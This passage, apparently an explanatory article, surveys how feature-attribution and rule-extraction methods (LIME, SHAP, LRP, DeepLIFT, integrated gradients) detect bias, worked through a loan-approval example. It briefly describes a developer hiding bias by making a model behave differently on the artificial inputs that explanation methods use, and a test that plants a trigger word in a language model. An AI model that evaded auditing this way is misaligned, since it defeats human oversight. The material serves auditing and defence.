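# How well feature-attribution and rule-extraction methods detect bias in datasets and models

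## What dataset bias and model bias are, and what an explanation can show

A machine-learning model learns a rule for making decisions from past examples. Each example has features (the facts of the case) and a label (the right answer, or what someone judged to be right). In a large neural network, the rule is encoded in millions of numbers that no person can read, so explanation methods are used to describe it in a form people can understand. LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT score each feature's contribution to a decision. Rule extraction approximates the model with a short set of if-then statements. Both approaches are commonly used to look for bias.

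"Bias" can mean that a dataset is skewed or that a model relies on something it should not. The two are easily confused because a model trained on skewed examples will often copy the skew, but they need separate evidence. Feature-attribution and rule-extraction methods probe a trained model, so what they find is at best a fact about that model, and a further step is needed to draw a conclusion about the data.

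### Bias in the data

Suppose a lender wants to automate its loan decisions. It has a record of each past applicant's income and postcode, and of the loan officer's decision. The town has two postcodes, Northside and Southside, and two groups of residents, A and B. Most of group A lives in Northside and most of group B in Southside. For years the officers refused nearly everyone from Southside, including people who could easily have repaid.

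Gu and Oelke (2019), in *Understanding Bias in Machine Learning*, call data biased when the sample a model learns from differs from the population it represents. The sample may leave part of a feature's range empty, a feature may correlate with the label only in the sample, or one label may vastly outnumber the other. The lender's files don't quite fit this definition, because a model should not learn from them even if they are a complete and accurate record of what the officers did. Dataset bias therefore has to include both patterns in the collected data that would not hold where people will use the model and patterns that record past unfair treatment.

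An artefact is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard example, a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the picture, and based its predictions largely on how common pneumonia was there.

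A pattern can correlate with a label without being an artefact. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that searches text for suspicious patterns. In film reviews, it found word patterns that raised the odds of one label about fivefold on average, but these were sentiment words, which a sentiment classifier should use. Telling an artefact from a legitimate signal takes knowledge of the subject.

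A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not depend. For lending in the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of one's rights under consumer-credit law.

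A proxy is a permitted feature, postcode being the standard example, that correlates with a protected attribute and can lead a model to treat groups differently. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes a feature's statistical capacity to stand in for race, which many features have to some degree, from a model's actual use of the feature, which is causal.

### Bias in the model

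Model bias also has two senses. Reliance means the model's output depends on a feature it should not use. Disparity means its decisions differ between groups, and people usually measure it with one of three gaps. In the definitions of these gaps, Ŷ = 1 means the model grants the loan, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay it, and G is the applicant's group.

- Demographic parity gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)
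- True-positive-rate gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)
- False-positive-rate gap: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Demographic parity holds when two groups have equal approval rates, regardless of who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages matched. They proposed "equal opportunity", which requires equal true-positive rates across groups, and the stricter "equalized odds", which also requires equal false-positive rates.

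Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and half of each group would repay. In group A, 80 applicants live in Northside, compared with 20 in group B. Nine in ten of the people who would repay earn above a certain threshold, compared with two in ten of those who would default. These shares are the same in both groups and both postcodes. The model, trained on the officers' verdicts, grants a loan to anyone in Northside who earns above the threshold.

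| Loans granted | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among all applicants | 44 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 0.33 |
| Among those who would repay | 36 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 0.54 |
| Among those who would default | 8 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.12 |

The applicants' group was not an input to the model, and in this town postcode carries no information about repayment. A model that used only income would grant 55 loans in each group, and all three gaps would disappear. Hiding the protected attribute does not work, because other features encode it redundantly, as Hardt and colleagues put it. According to *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025), deleting it can even make the decision depend more on its proxies.

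Reliance and disparity can also occur separately. If both groups lived evenly across the two postcodes, the same model would still refuse Southside applicants for no good reason, but every gap would be zero. If group B earned less on average, a model that used only income would show a gap in approval rates. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on outcomes, decisions and group membership, not on which features the model used. A lender also does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate the true-positive rate from its own records.

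Which sense of model bias matters in law is currently in dispute. The CFPB rule, published in April 2026, drops the older reading of the Act under which unequal effects alone could count as credit discrimination. Under the new text, a neutral criterion such as postcode counts only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or harming people by a protected characteristic. Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Explanation methods may reveal that a model uses a proxy, but no score computed from a model can establish what its makers intended, as the new test requires.

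### When a skewed dataset makes a reliant model

Data can be skewed or not, and a model can rely on the feature in question or not, which makes four combinations. The lender has skewed data and a model that relies on the feature. Gu and Oelke built a similar case from synthetic job applications, in which a company invited anyone who scored above 0.7 out of 1 on two of four skills, regardless of university. They then arranged the training data so that most applicants with those two skills came from one university. The network recommended skilled applicants from that university and tended to reject equally skilled ones from most others, and LRP gave the university considerable weight. In a version where the university was unrelated to the decision, changing the university barely changed the LRP scores. Any test of an explanation method also needs a case with neither skew nor reliance as a control.

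A model can also be unaffected by a skew in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava studied MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Their system found ten surface patterns that correlate with one of the answers. It then rewrote sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences, and checked whether a model's prediction changed. BERT, an older language model, used nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a closely related model, used six after training on the same data. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold.

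Part of the reason is that more than one rule usually fits the data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. A model could solve the task by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network used location. A convolutional network could not have done so, because its design makes it insensitive to position. All three rules score well on new test pictures with the same arrangement, so those pictures cannot show which rule a network uses. The network's accuracy fell to chance only when the researchers moved the shapes around. In the lender's case, if the officers had refused Southside applicants mainly because they earned less, income might carry all the useful information, and a model might not use postcode.

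A model can also rely on a feature even when the dataset the auditor examines is clean. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means they take one that somebody else trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own smaller one. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, trained a model to sort faces into old and young on photographs with too many old men and young women. They then retrained its last layer on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age, but the model still tended to classify men as old. They found the same effect without deliberately introducing a bias. Models first trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection with a tennis-ball class, reacted to a yellow circle after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, while models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

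A linear model shows the mechanism. Each training step changes the weights w by an amount proportional to (σ(w·x) − y)x, where x is the example's features, y its label and σ(w·x) the model's prediction, so a weight changes only if its feature is non-zero in some training example. If the lender buys a scoring model that penalises Southside and adapts it on applicants who all live in Northside, the Southside feature is always zero, so training leaves the penalty unchanged.

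It remains unsettled how hard inherited bias is to remove. Salman and colleagues were able to remove a planted bias by spreading its trigger evenly over the fine-tuning data and updating every layer, and Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data were enough. For language models, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that biases depend far more on the original training than on the later instruction data, but it studies cognitive biases, meaning human-like errors of judgement, so the result carries over only loosely. In any case, auditing the fine-tuning data alone is not enough to rule out inherited bias.

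### Attributions, surrogates and rules

An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much that feature contributed to one output of the model. For a Southside applicant with a good income, the scores might be +0.2 for income and −0.6 for postcode. Their meaning depends on the method, and often on what the method compares the applicant with.

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a linear formula, a small decision tree or a set of rules, fitted to imitate the complex model, either on all inputs or only on those near a single case. A rule is an if-then statement, such as "if the postcode is Southside, refuse", which a reader can compare directly with what the law allows.

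Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. It is a poor guide to whether the surrogate reproduces the model's bias, though it is a natural measure of quality. The lender's model grants 55 loans to its 200 applicants. The rule "grant a loan to everyone in Northside" agrees with it on 155 of them, a fidelity of 77.5%. The rule "grant a loan to everyone above the income threshold", which ignores postcode, agrees on 145, or 72.5%, the same as a rule that refuses everybody.

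### What counts as finding a bias

An explanation is a hit when it indicates a feature that the model relies on, and a miss when it fails to indicate such a feature. It is a false alarm when it indicates a feature the model does not use. If the officers' records are skewed and the model ignores postcode, an explanation that singles out postcode is a false alarm, even if it leads someone to discover the skew in the records.

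Whether an explanation reveals a bias depends largely on whether someone already suspects it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis from X-rays by reading a hospital tag. If she suspects the tag, she can check whether the explanation highlights it in tagged images. Otherwise, she may only look at untagged images.

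They measure detection differently depending on whether the user already suspects the artefact, in this case a tag in the image. If she does, they compare the explanation of a tagged image with an ideal one that marks only the tag. If she doesn't, they use untagged images and compare the explanations of a model that relies on the tag with those of a sound model, which does not. If the two look alike, the explanations would not alert her to the problem. To test for false alarms, they run a sound model on tagged images and check whether its explanations resemble those of the model that relies on the tag.

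All this counting requires knowing what the model relies on. Nobody knows this for a model used in practice, which is why people want an explanation. Comparing the explanation with what a human expert would look at can't replace this knowledge, because the model may have ignored what the expert finds important. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) notes that the field has no agreed way of comparing explanation methods, and that tests often resort to partly artificial data that contains a known false signal.

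In a planted-bias experiment, researchers paste a tag onto every training image of one class, train a model, and then check whether an explanation shows the tag. They also have to confirm that the model relies on the tag, because a model trained on a skewed dataset may not. Adebayo and colleagues add the tag to untagged images that the model assigns to another class, and measure the fraction that flip to the tag's class. They treat the model as reliant on the tag if that fraction is above 0.85, and as sound if it is below 0.1 for every signal they planted.

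Researchers who plant a bias can also vary its strength. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to between 0% and 95% of one class's training images. As that percentage rose, a larger share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch.

Planting a bias also yields proper error rates. The method in *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), for models that take an image and a text together, flagged every prediction that followed a planted image marker and 73.8% of those that followed a planted line of text, with no false alarms. It drew on pools of only 10 or 15 inputs per group, so a false-alarm rate of several per cent could easily have gone undetected.

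Planting a bias makes an experiment less realistic. A planted artefact tends to be conspicuous and in a known place, while natural biases are usually much subtler, as Salman and colleagues note about the yellow squares they planted. Planted-bias experiments give rates of hits and false alarms for biases like the planted ones. Mathematical results can establish what a type of method cannot reveal on any model that meets their assumptions. Biases found in real datasets show that a method has caught a bias at least once, but they don't show how many it missed. Studies of human users measure whether a person who looks at the explanation comes to the right conclusion about the model.

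## How LIME, SHAP, LRP and DeepLIFT compute their scores, and what each assumes

A planted bias is easiest to study in a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two inputs. Merit, x1, is 1 if the applicant meets the income threshold and 0 otherwise. The group marker, x2, is 1 if the applicant belongs to a favoured group. The model's output is

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

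where ReLU(t), a standard component of neural networks, equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. The lender grants a loan when the output is 1. Either input is enough for that, so a favoured applicant without merit, at (0,1), gets a loan that nobody else without merit can get. The model relies on the marker.

The marker's contribution is harder to determine for an applicant at (1,1), who has both the marker and merit. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there. The output drops to 0 only when both are removed. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same function to show that two common approaches, removing one feature at a time and measuring the gradient, give both features a score of 0 at (1,1).

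*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out that LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT all describe a prediction in the same form, g(z) = φ0 + Σ φi zi. Here zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φi is the feature's score, and φ0 is a constant. The methods differ in what "absent" means and in how they compute the scores.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, a four-step method designed to explain any model from its outputs alone.

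1. Describe the input as a list of parts, each present or absent. In a text the parts are words. In an image they are super-pixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts missing (deleted words, greyed-out patches) and run the model on each copy.
3. Weight each copy z by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls as the copies become less similar.
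4. Fit a linear formula g by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², with a non-zero weight for at most K features. The weights in g are the scores.

For the applicant at (1,1) there are only four possible copies: both features present, merit only, marker only, and neither. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula is 0.25 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, so the marker scores 0.5. If D² is the number of missing features, the marker's score works out at 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)). That is 0.44 for σ = 2, 0.27 for σ = 1 and 0.02 for σ = 0.5. A narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the copy with neither feature, and among the other three the output is always 1. (This uses the constant φ0 in Lundberg and Lee's version of LIME. Without it, as in the formula that Ribeiro and colleagues print, the score would lie between 0.5 and 0.67.)

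LIME therefore assumes that the model is close to linear around the input, over a region whose size the analyst picks. If another feature is enough to secure the same decision, a small region can hide the model's reliance on a protected attribute. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) raises the general concern that LIME's samples may all fall where the function is flat. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear formula fits the weighted samples, which is a sensible check for strongly curved models. It would not help here, because the fit improves as the region shrinks and the protected attribute's score disappears.

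LIME's explanations also depend on the parts into which it divides the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No particular patch makes a photograph sepia, so no list of patches can explain the decision. LIME could likewise miss a model's reliance on a tint that a scanner adds to every image from one hospital. LIME also limits each explanation to K features, so it may miss a model that treats groups differently through dozens of weak proxies, none of which is among the K.

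### SHAP

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Imagine adding the applicant's features one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output changes when the marker arrives. If the marker comes first, the output rises from 0 to 1. If it comes after merit, nothing changes. The average is 0.5, and merit gets the other 0.5. With M features, the general formula is

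φi = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Lundberg and Lee showed that these are the only scores of the additive form that meet three conditions, one of which is that the scores and the constant add up to the model's output.

The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so in practice software samples them. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, is LIME with different weights and no kernel width to choose. It gives a set of |z| present features the weight (M − 1)/[C(M, |z|) |z| (M − |z|)], where C(M, |z|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when all features are present or none are. In the lender's model, this forces the fitted formula to match f(0,0) = 0 and f(1,1) = 1, and by symmetry the marker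 scores 0.5.

It remains to define v(S). A model needs a value for every input, so the absent features must be filled in somehow. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features that are present. Because this is difficult to compute, they offer two approximations. One fills in the absent features from other people's records, as though features were independent. The other fills in averages, which also assumes the model is linear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), distinguishes the version that conditions on the present features from the version that substitutes values regardless of them. The two agree only when the features are independent, and a protected attribute is not independent of its proxies. The next section gives the mathematics for dependent features.

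Even when features are independent, SHAP's scores depend on the comparison records used to fill in omitted features. At (1,1), the marker scores 0.5 when the comparison is with an applicant who has neither merit nor marker, and 0 when it is with an applicant who has at least one of them. The marker's average score is therefore only 0.125 if the comparison records contain the four types of applicant in equal numbers, and 0 if they contain only members of the favoured group. A lender that has rarely dealt with anyone outside that group could run SHAP on its own customers, get tiny scores for the marker, and wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses it.

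### When the model misreads missing features

LIME and SHAP depend on how the model responds to artificial inputs of a kind that may not have appeared in its training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image model that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour, the model switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still fully visible. LIME or SHAP would wrongly credit those patches with supporting the tumour diagnosis.

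This systematic distortion is called "missingness bias". To measure it, Sridhar and colleagues remove features at random and compare how often the model predicts each class before and after. They express the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 when they match. Random errors in both directions would largely cancel out, but in the brain scans the predictions moved consistently towards "healthy".

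Earlier remedies fill the gaps with realistic content, retrain the model on incomplete inputs, or redesign it to accept them. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a small correction, Wz + b, to its class scores z. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on an incomplete input matches the original prediction on the complete one. Across eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and patient records, this often reduced the distortion more than retraining did. On the brain scans, it also improved LIME's and SHAP's rankings, as measured by how well the top-ranked features alone preserved the model's confidence. XGBoost, a popular model for tables, has built-in support for missing values, but that support made the distortion worse on two of three datasets.

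The correction produces a new model, so the scores explain that model instead of the one being checked for bias. It also learns to restore the original prediction even when the model relied on the missing feature, which might make a feature such as a hospital tag look less important than it is. This effect is probably limited, because the correction works only on class scores and has no information about which feature is missing, but a planted artefact could test this. A developer can also exploit the distortion to hide bias, by building a model that ignores race or gender only on the artificial inputs that explanation methods use.

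### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient ∂f/∂xi is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes slightly. Neural-network software already computes gradients for training, so obtaining them takes little extra computation. At (1,1) the lender's function is flat in every direction, so both inputs score 0.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the limits of gradients with an investment example. Someone puts $100,000 into an asset that will be worth 1.05 times as much in ten years and $1,000 into one that will be worth ten times as much. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second asset. But the first asset supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the two contributions, $105,000 and $10,000,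 and this "gradient × input" calculation is a common attribution method. It still gives a score of 0 at (1,1), because the gradient there is 0. Saliency maps, another popular variant, keep only the gradient's absolute value, so they don't show whether a feature counted for or against the applicant.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, solve the flatness problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

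IGi = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1

On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), the lender's output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for the marker is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the marker scores 0.5. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is 1 here. Software adds up gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores' total is close to f(x) − f(x′).

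The method assumes that the reference input represents the absence of any signal. The recommended reference is a black image for object recognition and an all-zero vector for text. Because the score includes the factor (xi − x′i), a feature that equals its reference value scores exactly 0, however much the model relies on it. With a black reference, for example, a black mark on a photograph scores 0.

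The scores also fail to show the bias against the applicant at (0,0), who has neither merit nor marker and is refused a loan that a favoured applicant with the same income would get. This applicant is identical to the reference input, so every score is 0. If the reference is instead (0,1), a favoured applicant without merit, the marker scores −1 and the bias is clear. An auditor who already suspects the marker can choose that reference, but the scores from an all-zero default give no reason to try it.

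The straight-line path used by integrated gradients is also a choice. Suppose a lender requires both merit (x1) and the marker (x2), with output min(x1, x2), where both can exceed 1. Sundararajan and colleagues compute that for an input of (1,3), with (0,0) as the reference, integrated gradients give x1 all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The difference is substantial for a bias audit because integrated gradients give the marker a score of 0 even though the loan requires it.

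### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP works backwards through a neural network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output neuron a "relevance" equal to the output itself. Each neuron j then passes its relevance Rj down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. If neuron i has activation xi and connects to j with weight wij, it supplied zij = xi wij and receives

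Ri←j = (zij / zj) × Rj, where zj = Σ zij + bj

Here bj is neuron j's "bias", a constant built into the neuron that has nothing to do with unfairness. A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above, and the process repeats down to the input. The guiding principle, conservation, is that relevance should add up to f(x) at every layer.

When zj is close to 0 the division blows up, so there are modified rules. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to zj, or subtracts it if zj is negative. The alpha-beta rule separates positive from negative contributions:

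Ri←j = (α zij⁺/zj⁺ + β zij⁻/zj⁻) × Rj, where α + β = 1

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions.

In the lender's network, the output neuron computes 1 − h, where h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1,1), h is 0, so the whole output of 1 comes from the constant. Under the epsilon rule, the constant absorbs all the relevance and both inputs score 0. This agrees with Ancona and colleagues' proof that the epsilon rule is the same as gradient × input in networks whose only non-linear components are ReLUs. Bach and colleagues also allow a neuron to pass its constant's share back to the neurons that feed it. Doing that at both layers gives merit and the marker 0.5 each.

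Conservation alone does not determine which scores are right. Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note that a method could assign all the relevance to the first pixel of every image and still conserve it. They derive propagation rules from a Taylor approximation at each neuron and require all scores to be positive or zero. This assumes that nothing in the input counts against the decision. If a model marks applicants down for living in Southside, these rules could never give the postcode a negative score.

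Scores can also depend on how the network is built. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is the same function as the lender's. The z-plus rule gives the marker 0.5 in this version, because the inputs contribute positively through the first term, but 0 in the original. Two lenders whose models make the same decision on every applicant could therefore get different answers about whether the marker mattered.

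Ancona and colleagues found that LRP's epsilon rule gave very large scores to a few features in networks with sigmoid or softplus units. These units are smooth alternatives to ReLU whose output is not 0 when their input is 0. An analyst who took the scores at face value could suspect features that the model barely uses.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also works backwards through the network, but it follows differences from a reference input. For every neuron, Shrikumar and colleagues compute Δt = t − t⁰, the activation on the actual input minus the activation on the reference. The scores have to add up to the difference in the output. To find them, DeepLIFT gives each step in the network a multiplier, the contribution per unit of difference:

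- For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight.
- For a non-linear component y = f(x), the rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx.

DeepLIFT computes a feature's score by multiplying the Δy/Δx ratios along each path from input to output, adding up the results, and multiplying the sum by the feature's difference from its reference value. Because it uses these ratios instead of gradients, the score can be non-zero where the function is flat.

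In the lender's network, the sum inside the ReLU is 1 at the reference (0,0) and −1 at (1,1), a change of −2. The ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so its multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The marker has weight −1 in the sum, the ReLU has weight −1 in the output, and the marker changes by 1, so the marker's score is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) × 1 = 0.5.

This also shows why LRP gave it a score of 0. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to 0. The ReLU outputs 1 at the reference input, and DeepLIFT's scores reflect the fall from 1 to 0. LRP compares the ReLU's output of 0 with a reference of 0, so there is no change to attribute.

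DeepLIFT is similar to integrated gradients but takes less computation, since it needs only one backward pass. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that DeepLIFT's rescale rule amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods usually gave very similar scores. The scores differed in networks that multiply activations together, such as LSTMs, an older type of text model, where DeepLIFT's scores no longer added up to the change in output.

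The analyst again has to choose the reference, and Shrikumar and colleagues suggest first asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used a blank image for handwritten digits. For DNA, they used the average frequency of each letter or shuffled versions of the same sequence.

The rescale rule can also misassign credit when a decision needs two features at once. For min(x1, x2), it gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on artificial DNA sequences in which one label required two short patterns to be present. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and the rescale rule all sometimes failed to give one of the patterns a positive score. A second version of DeepLIFT, called RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions separately. Using it in the network's final layers corrected these misses, but it can also pick up noise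 that the rescale rule suppresses.

### Comparing the scores

The table gives the marker's score for three applicants, with (0,0) as the reference wherever a method needs one.

| Method | Merit and marker (1,1) | Marker only (0,1) | Neither (0,0) | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | Effect of a tiny change in the marker |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | Share of the output that leads back to the marker |
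| LIME | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Slope of the best linear fit nearby |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Average change when the marker arrives |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Marker's part in the rise from the reference |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | The same, estimated neuron by neuron |

At (1,1), a score of 0 correctly reflects that this applicant would have got the loan without the marker, but it would mislead anyone checking whether the model relies on the marker at all. A score of 0.5 is a better warning of that reliance, but it is a convention for dividing credit between two features that were each sufficient.

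At (0,1) the marker alone determines the output, and four of the methods give it full credit. The epsilon rule gives it 0 because the constant again absorbs all the relevance. The gradient is undefined there because the function has a kink, and software usually returns 0. An auditor would do best to explain decisions on applicants who have the marker and little else in their favour.

Most of these disagreements arise because the function is nonlinear. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients, epsilon-rule LRP and DeepLIFT give identical scores for a linear model when the reference input is zero. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a study should therefore report its reference input, feature-removal method and propagation rule along with the scores.

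### Unit tests with known answers

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built *XAI-Units*, a set of tests for attribution methods modelled on software unit tests. They set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behaviour, then worked out what the scores should be. The table gives the mean squared error of several methods on four of the tests (lower is better).

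| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Meaningful zeros | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| LIME, without a feature limit | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

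All the methods handle a plain weighted sum. Gradient × input fails on "meaningful zeros", which are features whose value of 0 affects the output, such as a heart rate of 0, because it multiplies by the input and so gives them a score of 0. Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between their results presumably comes from the estimation. A report that says only "we used SHAP" omits an important detail, which is the estimator used.

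The conflict test, in which one feature cancels the effect of another, is the most relevant to discrimination. Suppose a lender's model computes ReLU(x1 − 2x2), where x1 is merit and x2 marks a disfavoured group. An applicant with merit scores 1 without the marker and 0 with it, so the marker is the only reason for refusing an applicant at (1,1). Yet the gradient, integrated gradients, epsilon-rule LRP and DeepLIFT's rescale rule all give the marker 0, because the ReLU stays at 0 from the reference to the input. SHAP and DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule both give merit +0.5 and the marker −0.5. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) also concludes that gradient-based methods generally fail to capture such conflicts.

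Hand-built networks may exaggerate the problem. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same conflict data, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, slightly below that of Shapley sampling. They suspect that training spreads the conflict over many neurons, so some of the signal survives. The researchers also chose to derive the "correct" scores by setting features to a reference value, usually 0, which gives an advantage to methods that define a contribution in a similar way.

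DeepLIFT should give no weight to features that cannot affect a classifier's prediction. In a test on a classifier with some such features, the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods, produced an average error of 62.9. Captum applied a normalisation step at the wrong point, and moving the step to the right place reduced the error to 0. An auditor who relied on the default settings could have wrongly concluded that a model used features that had no effect on its predictions.

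The remaining tests use trained models for images and text. In the image test, Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds. When background and shape were unrelated, 94% to 96% of a convolutional network's attribution fell on the shape. When certain backgrounds usually came with certain shapes, the share dropped to between 50% and 53%, as expected if the network had started using the background. For a vision transformer, the share was only 68% to 71% with unrelated backgrounds. Because its weights were learned rather than set by hand, it is unclear whether the model used the background or the explanation was wrong.

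For text, they trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, and measured how much of the attribution each method assigned to that word. Removing one word at a time assigned it 100%, compared with 67% for Shapley sampling, 37% for LIME, 14% for Kernel SHAP and 4% for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients follows a straight line between inputs, which makes little sense for text because nothing lies halfway between two words. Removing one word at a time, the simplest method, worked best because the trigger word determined the response by itself. In the lender's model, the same method gives the marker a score of 0 at (1,1), where merit would have been enough. With a second version of the language model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method assigned the trigger word more than 8%.

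## What mathematics says attribution scores can and cannot reveal

Unlike experiments on hand-built networks, a proof about a method covers every model that meets its assumptions. Much of the theory concerns correlated features, such as a protected attribute and its proxies.

### Correlated features and the two versions of SHAP

Suppose a lender's model outputs the length of an applicant's credit history, x1, and ignores the applicant's age, x2. Both features are standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and they have correlation r, since older people tend to have longer histories. Interventional SHAP computes the model's expected output by filling in missing features with values from the whole population. Conditional SHAP, which some authors call observational, uses values from people who share the applicant's known features.

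| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Credit history | x1 | x1 |
| Age | 0 | r·x2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

Adding age never changes the interventional value, so age's interventional score is 0. Its conditional score, averaged over the two possible orders of adding the features, is ½[(r·x2 − 0) + (x1 − x1)] = r·x2/2. With a correlation of 0.8, age gets a conditional score of 0.4 for an applicant one standard deviation older than average, even though the model does not use age.

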